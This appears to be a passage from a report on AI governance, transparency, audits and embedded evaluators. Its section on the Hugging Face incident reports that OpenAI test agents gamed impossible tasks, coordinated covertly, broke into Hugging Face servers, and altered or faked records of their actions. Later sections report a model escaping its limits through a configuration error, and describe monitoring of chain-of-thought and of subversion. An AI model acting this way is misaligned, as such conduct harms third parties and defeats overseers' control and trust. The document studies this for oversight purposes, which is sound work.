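The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Proposals pending in Congress include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept incident reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as its own. A new federal law could therefore replace the state duties or strengthen them.

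The White House has drawn up a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. In August 2026, Semafor reported that officials had briefed a handful of companies on it and said they would not release it publicly. Some in the industry feared that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. It may have good reasons for secrecy, because a list of exactly what the government tests could help a developer prepare its model to pass. But if a company announces that its model has been through such a review, nobody outside can tell what the review required.

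### How complete the published records are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what companies publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, compute and labour; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven of the companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information, partly using AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

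The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The researchers suggest that companies in this group want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

Companies' scores for data and compute were among the lowest. The compute indicators separately cover the final training run and the total including experiments, much like the two totals that a decision record should give. They also cover how a company divides its compute among teams. Nobody outside OpenAI had that figure for its Superalignment promise. Some companies have started to disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, reported training compute of $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for its main model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.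 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored a different set of companies. Changes in individual companies' scores are better evidence of a decline in transparency, though the new indicators affect them too. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost only 2 and Anthropic 5. A tougher test alone would not obviously produce such different results.

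The Index also partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Signatories of the European code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they said more about topics like usage policies. This does not show that the code made anyone more open about data or compute, and the European duties had applied for only a few months.

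A more basic gap for scaling decisions is that the Index's 2025 list has no separate indicator for how a company decides to release a model. The first two editions looked at this, but the 2025 list covers only the stages of a release and risk thresholds. A developer could therefore score well without revealing anything about who approved a model. A low score shows only that a company publishes little, since it may keep excellent records in private.

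Studies of ordinary documentation find similar omissions. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 21 empirical studies alongside the 37 proposed methods for evidence that documents inform later users, help teams work together, prompt ethical reflection or improve governance in general. Support was mixed on all four. The studies of public model cards found that fewer than 30% contained evaluation results and that some gave the wrong licence, which could lead a user to break the actual terms unknowingly. These findings cover public cards in general, many of them for small models. The largest developers usually publish test results, but their cards sometimes omit the reasoning, as Samadi complained.

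Winecoff and Bogen found that companies seldom reward documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it, and that the people who write it are often not the ones who benefit. A legal duty might therefore give companies an incentive they would otherwise lack. But they also found that staff who write for compliance may overlook problems that the rules do not mention. Under SB 53, a team could fill in every required item without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

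### Late and missing cards

Outsiders have caught several companies breaking, or appearing to break, a promise to publish. They take a dated promise, find a model's release date, and look for the document that should have come with it. Critics can hold Google, OpenAI, xAI and others to the written promises they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, with exceptions for sensitive information.

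Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after it released the "experimental" model to the public. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. That November, it published a separate safety report with Gemini 3 Pro. The criticism may have contributed to that decision, but Google was also preparing for new laws by then.

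OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get one. That reasoning had some merit, because OpenAI was about to release the more capable o3 with a card. But GPT-4.1 was a new model that many businesses would use, and the company had published cards for less capable models. A month later it opened a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1. The page gave some of the results that a card would have contained, but did not explain why OpenAI had decided to release the model.

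The comparison exposed two delays at xAI. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project, an American non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out that the deadline had passed. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a system card and a finished framework.

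These checks worked without access to the companies' files because the dates were public. In at least two of the cases, a missing document eventually appeared. But the checks could not establish what the companies had done before release. Without a decision record, a reader cannot tell whether a card published six weeks late describes tests completed by launch day or tests run after the complaints.

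SB 53 would now settle some of these arguments. A developer cannot avoid the transparency report by calling a publicly available model "experimental", unless it makes the model available mainly for development or evaluation. Google might have tried to rely on that exception in March 2025, but it would be hard to apply to a model open to millions of people. GPT-4.1 is a harder case. The duty depends on whether a model's training compute exceeds $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is a more definite test than the word "frontier". Outsiders still could not apply it to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute.

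### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known test of SB 53 so far also began with a comparison of two published documents. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said in its system card that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a model at that level goes into large-scale internal use. The Midas Project compared the two documents and alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without those safeguards. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the alleged conduct would break the law as well as the company's promise.

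OpenAI denied it. In the card, the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of steps. OpenAI told *Fortune* that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group agreed, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project replied that the tests could not rule out autonomy, and other critics thought the original wording was clear.

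The critics' reading fits the text better, since the requirement for High cyber capability does not itself mention autonomy. If OpenAI meant something narrower than it wrote, it could have corrected the framework before the release and published its reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 provides. A court might still find that OpenAI did not break the law, either because the wording was ambiguous or because the safeguards it did have were enough.

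California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. The state has since sued OpenAI, but as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on the Midas Project's allegation. A decision record from before the release could have helped either side. If the Safety Advisory Group had written in January that it read the rule as requiring both conditions, OpenAI could have shown that it had not invented this reading to excuse the release.

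A similar complaint might now be harder to bring. In May 2026 OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California's law requires. It describes the Preparedness Framework as a companion document that includes practices beyond the current legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework promises "appropriate" safety measures but does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's specific rule about misalignment at High cyber capability. Someone who caught OpenAI breaking that rule today would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework still counts as part of its legal framework. The ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

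### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. Through these requests it can obtain technical documentation and other records that developers do not have to publish. It can fine a company that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request does not imply wrongdoing, and the Commission appears not to have issued any fines under these powers by early December.

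Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53's publishing and reporting rules, and there is no public sign that any company has paid one. The law is less than a year old, and complaints about its first months may still be under investigation. The state's first yearly reports on safety incidents and on employees' disclosures are due from 1 January 2027. The law defines an incident so narrowly that the first incident report could contain very few cases, even after a year in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

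## Checking the records from outside

Journalists and campaigners found the late and missing model cards by comparing public dates. An outsider has to read a company's entry on a training run, examine the evidence it cites and talk to the people involved to learn whether the company had good reasons for the run and wrote them down in time. OpenAI and Anthropic began to let outsiders do some of this work in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

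### How an audit would proceed

Suppose an auditor arrives in January 2027 at the invented company that trains model K. She first chooses a claim that the evidence could contradict: "in 2026 we wrote a full entry for every large extension of an RL run before the run passed its old limit". "We train responsibly" would be too vague. She and the company agree on a figure for "large". A company could write every entry on time and still make reckless decisions, so she adds a second claim, that each entry disclosed the test results the decision's owner had that day.

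She and the company then agree on access in writing. To test these claims, she needs the log, the fingerprints held by an outsider, the job scheduler, the cloud bills, the raw test results and private conversations with staff. The agreement also covers who may redact her report and on what grounds. This is much easier to settle before anyone knows what she will find.

The log contains 40 large extensions, and she has time for a sample of 12. She draws them at random, because the company might steer her towards its best work. If six of the 40 entries were late, the chance that her sample would miss all six is

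$$\frac{28 \times 27 \times 26 \times 25 \times 24 \times 23}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36 \times 35} \approx 0.10.$$

If only one were late, she would miss it 70% of the time. So she also reads the largest extensions and every entry where the owner overruled an objection.

One of these is Helen Garside's extension of RL run 7. The fingerprint lodged on 9 March matches Garside's entry, and the training log shows that the run passed its old limit on 10 March, so the entry was written before the run passed that limit. The entry cites a test report of nine altered tests in 200 attempts. The auditor obtains the 200 attempts and counts 12, which agrees with the company's later correction. The auditor still has to find out whether anyone knew the true count before Garside approved the run, so she searches the evaluation team's messages from that week.

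She interviews Owen Pratt without his managers present and asks what he told Garside that is missing from the entry. She also speaks to the committee member who voted against the extension. People forget things and hold grudges, so she uses their answers mainly to find documents.

She compares the log with the scheduler's records and the bills to find decisions missing from the log, as the earlier auditor did with the sixteen "benchmark" jobs. For decisions that use no chips, such as ignoring a warning, she can ask several members of a team separately to name the year's most important decisions, then check whether each one is in the log.

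Her published report lists the claims, the access she had, how she chose her sample, and anything the company refused to provide. The company may correct factual errors and remove confidential details. She marks each removal and explains whether it affects her conclusions. Because she read only a sample, she can't state that all 40 entries were on time, even if every one she read was.

### What each level of access can settle

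An outsider with only public documents can check whether a company published what it promised and whether its statements conflict, but can't tell what evidence the company had when it made a decision.

An evaluator who can query a model can also test what it does. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and received updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. At the invented company, an evaluator with similar access could repeat the 40 hacking tasks, but the result would test Garside's evidence only if the evaluator used the version of K that existed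 on 5 March. Querying the model would not show whether Garside had read the report.

Researchers often classify access by how much of the model an evaluator can see, from "black-box" (only its answers) to "white-box" (its internal calculations as well). Access to documents and staff is separate, so someone with every parameter of model K might still not know that Pratt had objected.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an audit needs, and how much of that access extra data or compute can replace. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how many layers of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it got, and how large it was.

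In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10, while more access to the model's internals usually reduced it by only 0.01–0.03. This makes sense, because the difference between the groups depends on the classifier's answers.

The second task was to detect a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw scores added 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers added about another 0.11 in total. The models were tiny, with five input features, so these figures may not carry over to large ones. Still,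 the result gives auditors a reason to ask how they know which model is answering their queries.

In the third task, the probes were used to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers, they scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for the missing access. On kinds of lies that the probes had not trained on, however, even those with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, down from 0.99. More access sometimes worsened their performance on new kinds of lies.

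Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three resources, so a company that refuses one kind of access might offer more data instead. Such a trade is reasonable for testing a model. They suggest their method could also cover internal documents and logs but have not tried this, and it is hard to see what could replace a missing decision record.

### The Hugging Face incident

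In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined in. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and gained control of some of its servers.

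The Decoder reported that METR then called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of this incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found and the conditions they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

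OpenAI planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their drafts that this left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but the investigators had free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth roughly \$400,000.

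The investigators could not query the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.

They concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the automatic scoring program worked than to steal answers. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them. Many were also interested in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked steps, apparently to test the technique.

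OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some quantities and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

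They could check some of the evidence independently. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check is similar to comparing a log with a cloud bill, and it gives good reason to trust the broad account.

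OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had deleted or edited messages. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes that they sometimes caught late, and it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

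The investigation covered seven agreed questions. OpenAI had asked the investigators to add one of them, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The others concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and cooperation. None covered who at OpenAI had approved the test setup, or who had judged the unauthorised traffic in May to be minor. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Their account therefore describes the agents' actions in detail but includes almost nothing about people's decisions, including OpenAI's later decisions to pause some of its training.

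### Redwood's review of a training mistake

Another review in 2026 dealt with a mistake in training. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch bad intentions. If the grader, the program that scores the model's attempts, can see this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it will do. OpenAI built a system to detect this exposure, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. After investigating, it concluded that this had probably not made the models' reasoning much less useful to monitors.

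OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its public account. Redwood's reviewers judged the written evidence and did not inspect the training runs. The draft lacked some important facts, and OpenAI added answers to the reviewers' most important questions before publishing. The researcher who wrote Redwood's review mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The researcher also estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning harmful aims.

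The remaining doubt was about quantity. OpenAI's tests could have missed a small effect, for example if seeing the reasoning had changed only 1% of the scores. The reviewer supposed that the RL run might have used ten trillion tokens and that graders had seen the reasoning in 1.5% of the attempts:

$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ tokens.}$$

Even this small share would be more RL than almost any published study had used to test how quickly such pressure degrades a model's reasoning. OpenAI knew the scale of its RL but treated it as commercially sensitive, so its public account omitted the figure, which the reviewer called the most important fact about the situation. An itemised record of compute would include the figure, and a reviewer could use it under a confidentiality agreement without publishing it.

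The reviewer also judged the evidence by three standards. OpenAI's conclusion looks very reasonable if the reader assumes the best about whatever the company left unsaid, somewhat weaker if the reader ignores claims made without evidence, and not convincing at all if the reader assumes the worst. Stating the standard this way is useful in any audit based on documents that the company chose.

### Embedded evaluators

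An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal models, records and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access".

Six days later Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed", speak directly to staff, and check that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. An auditor of decision records would need the same access. But Anthropic also wrote that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what evaluators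 should see or how they should report it. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They differ widely in scope, as the terms quoted by thezvi show.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limits |
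|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
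| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo will test four claims, in which "subversion" means covertly working against the developer:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
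- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These are good claims to audit because a single clear counterexample would refute the second or third. They are also hard to confirm, since finding no subversion in a sample of internal use does not show that none occurred.

Six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI will see relevant code and data, unfinished versions of models, and records of reinforcement learning runs that include the models' reasoning and scores, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from them, and Apollo can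 explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if somebody not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. Under these rules, Pratt would have to let his employer know he wanted to talk, and it could then decline to confirm what he said, though Apollo could report the refusal.

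Critics say that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

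OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were testing. This response has some merit, since an assessor studying one RL run may not need the whole company's messages, and four limited projects are easier to start than one with unlimited access.

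Scope is a bigger problem for studying decisions because, as Thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that OpenAI's largest RL run had produced a well-behaved model without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the test results before the run went ahead. The follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 comes closest to checking this, because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

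### The dispute over publication

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said this was still true on 5 October, though one of them said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

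Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

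OpenAI's earlier practice was less consistent. Its staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a trial of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and gave the company a 61-page report on the flaws they found. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Apollo's later terms are better because Apollo can explain redactions.

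The companies have legitimate secrets to protect. An evaluator who spends four months with a developer's training methods could take what she learned to a competitor, even without copying a file. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Publishing details of a flaw in a monitoring system could also help someone exploit it before the developer fixes it.

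These reasons justify letting a company redact details more than letting it approve conclusions. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and essential evidence, as the scale of OpenAI's RL was in Redwood's review. An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests letting companies correct errors and identify security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The evaluator would still publish her conclusion and the reasons for any redactions, and say whether there was a serious disagreement. This would take the final decision away from the company, but the reviewer would also need access to the secrets, and somebody would have to choose the reviewer.

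### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

More than 100 researchers signed a public letter on 18 September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. Accenture may struggle to meet the second condition, because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude.

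In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters noted that the accord leaves open how to carry it out. ITPro reported that OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. The 2025 version of California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and letting the public report the auditors' misconduct.

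| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Anthropic, unless the contract limits this |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies; terms for the others are unclear | Either side can decline a further phase |
| White House Accord | Left open | Left open | Left open |
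| Illinois audit | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The developer, but it still owes an audit every year |
| California registry | Whoever commissions the audit, from enrolled auditors | Presumably the same client | The client, though the public could report misconduct by the auditor |

METR has more freedom than a contractor when it pays for its own work, and Anthropic was in talks with METR about an arrangement on those terms. But an evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Evaluators who need to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. The Hugging Face investigators took no payment from OpenAI but still weighed how their wording might affect companies' willingness to admit outsiders.

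Illinois removes part of that pressure, because a developer that dismisses a critical auditor will have to find another, though it could still look for a more lenient one. A registry like California's would help clients and the public identify auditors and complain about them, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor does good work.

Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, which is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed. Financial auditing offers a less drastic arrangement. American public companies still pay their auditors, but since 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to appoint them, and a separate oversight board inspects their work. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector, so if Faculty gave Anthropic an undeserved pass, nobody outside the two companies would be responsible for reviewing the evaluation.

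## A worked reconstruction: OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its training several times between July and October 2026. The outsiders it admitted that summer studied its agents' behaviour and its monitoring system, but none appears to have published an account of how the company decided to stop or resume. Everyone else has to reconstruct those decisions from OpenAI's posts and press reports.

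### The dates

Most of the dates come from OpenAI. On 7 August it wrote about the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement of 23 October, and OpenAI described its staged reviews on 18 November. The last column of the table gives the day the public could first read about each event.

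| Date in 2026 | Event | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI stops frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then lets the work resume job by job. | The stop: 18 August |
| Late July or early August | OpenAI pauses RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. | 18 August |
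| 6 or 7 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules. | 7 August |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned RL run is still on hold. | Same day |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run. | 1 September |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra its first Critical model. | Same day |
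| 20 September | A model in training uses a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models. | Late September |
| Unknown | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra. | 28 September |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes RL training and internal use of its frontier models. | 23 October |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its staged reviews and confirms that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. | Same day |

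The sources disagree on two dates. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night", but on 18 August it dated the finding to 7 August itself. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, places the September incident on 2 September, whereas IT之家 gives 20 September. The later date fits better, because OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. From 2 September the gap would have been 29 days, so the earlier date is probably a typo for 20 September.

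The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей*, a Russian report based on Reuters, calls the September stop OpenAI's second pause in three months. It mentions that shortly before the stop, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI attributes the stop to the configuration error, although readers of the report could easily conclude that the news caused it. The count of two is debatable because OpenAI has described at least five stops, some of them overlapping: code-running models in July, RL training on models intended for deployment, Astra work that fell short of the new security rules, the largest RL run, and the September halt. A log with one entry for "the pause" would merge decisions that may have had different owners and reasons.

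On 28 September Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI gave only a general reason, that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. At the start of September it had called the previous version of Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the press report is right, the next version fell short in the same respect within a month. OpenAI does not appear to have published the test results or the standard the model missed.

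### When the two-week pause began

The RL pause most likely began between 20 July and 4 August, though OpenAI's posts of August and September do not give the exact date. On 18 August the company wrote about the two-week pause as if it were over, so a full fourteen days must have begun by 4 August. On 1 September it placed the pause after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had copied the agents' message board by 20 July, so it knew something was wrong by then.

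In its 18 August post, OpenAI presented the slowdown as a response to the incident together with early evidence that Astra might be Critical. But it reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 or 7 August, at least two days after the latest likely start of the two-week pause. Staff may have seen worrying results a little earlier, since OpenAI said the tests had taken place "over the past few days". Even so, the Astra finding explains the long hold on the largest run better than it explains the two-week pause.

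### The restart of 28 August, field by field

OpenAI announced the restart four days later, in one sentence of a post that was mainly about releasing Astra. The table below compares OpenAI's public statements with the fields of a decision record. It splits the evidence field into the criteria for restarting and the results that met them, and adds a field for the start of the hold.

| Field | Mark | What OpenAI disclosed |
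|---|---|---|
| Decision | Stated | It restarted a large RL run, apparently for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. |
| Size | Absent | It called the run its "largest planned" one but gave no figure in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. |
| Start of the hold | Absent | The run was on hold by 18 August. |
| Trigger | Partly stated | It had put new safety and security requirements in place. |
| Options rejected | Absent | It did smaller-scale training first, but did not mention considering a smaller run or a longer wait. |
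| Criteria for restarting | Partly stated | It named the kinds of safeguard but no pass marks. |
| Results that met them | Absent | The results it published concern Astra as prepared for release. |
| Expected effects | Absent | None for this run. |
| Objections and replies | Absent | None. |
| Owner | Absent | "We". |
| Conditions for stopping | Partly stated | A general rule covers serious alerts from the monitoring system. |
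| Date of review | Absent | None. |
| Outcome | Partly stated | It stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, without saying whether this run was among them. |

It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. In August OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests that it had not, but in September the company said it had "restarted" the run. If training was already under way, the missing size should be given as two figures, the compute used before the hold and the compute still to come.

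Without the number of chips, nobody outside can calculate how much training the two-week pause prevented either. If OpenAI stopped 10,000 H100s that would otherwise have run at 40% utilisation, it gave up

$$10^{4} \times (14 \times 86{,}400) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

With 500,000 chips, the figure would be $2.4 \times 10^{26}$. Both figures are possible, since OpenAI has access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The smaller figure is about half of Europe's threshold for a model with systemic risk, and the larger is more than twice the American threshold.

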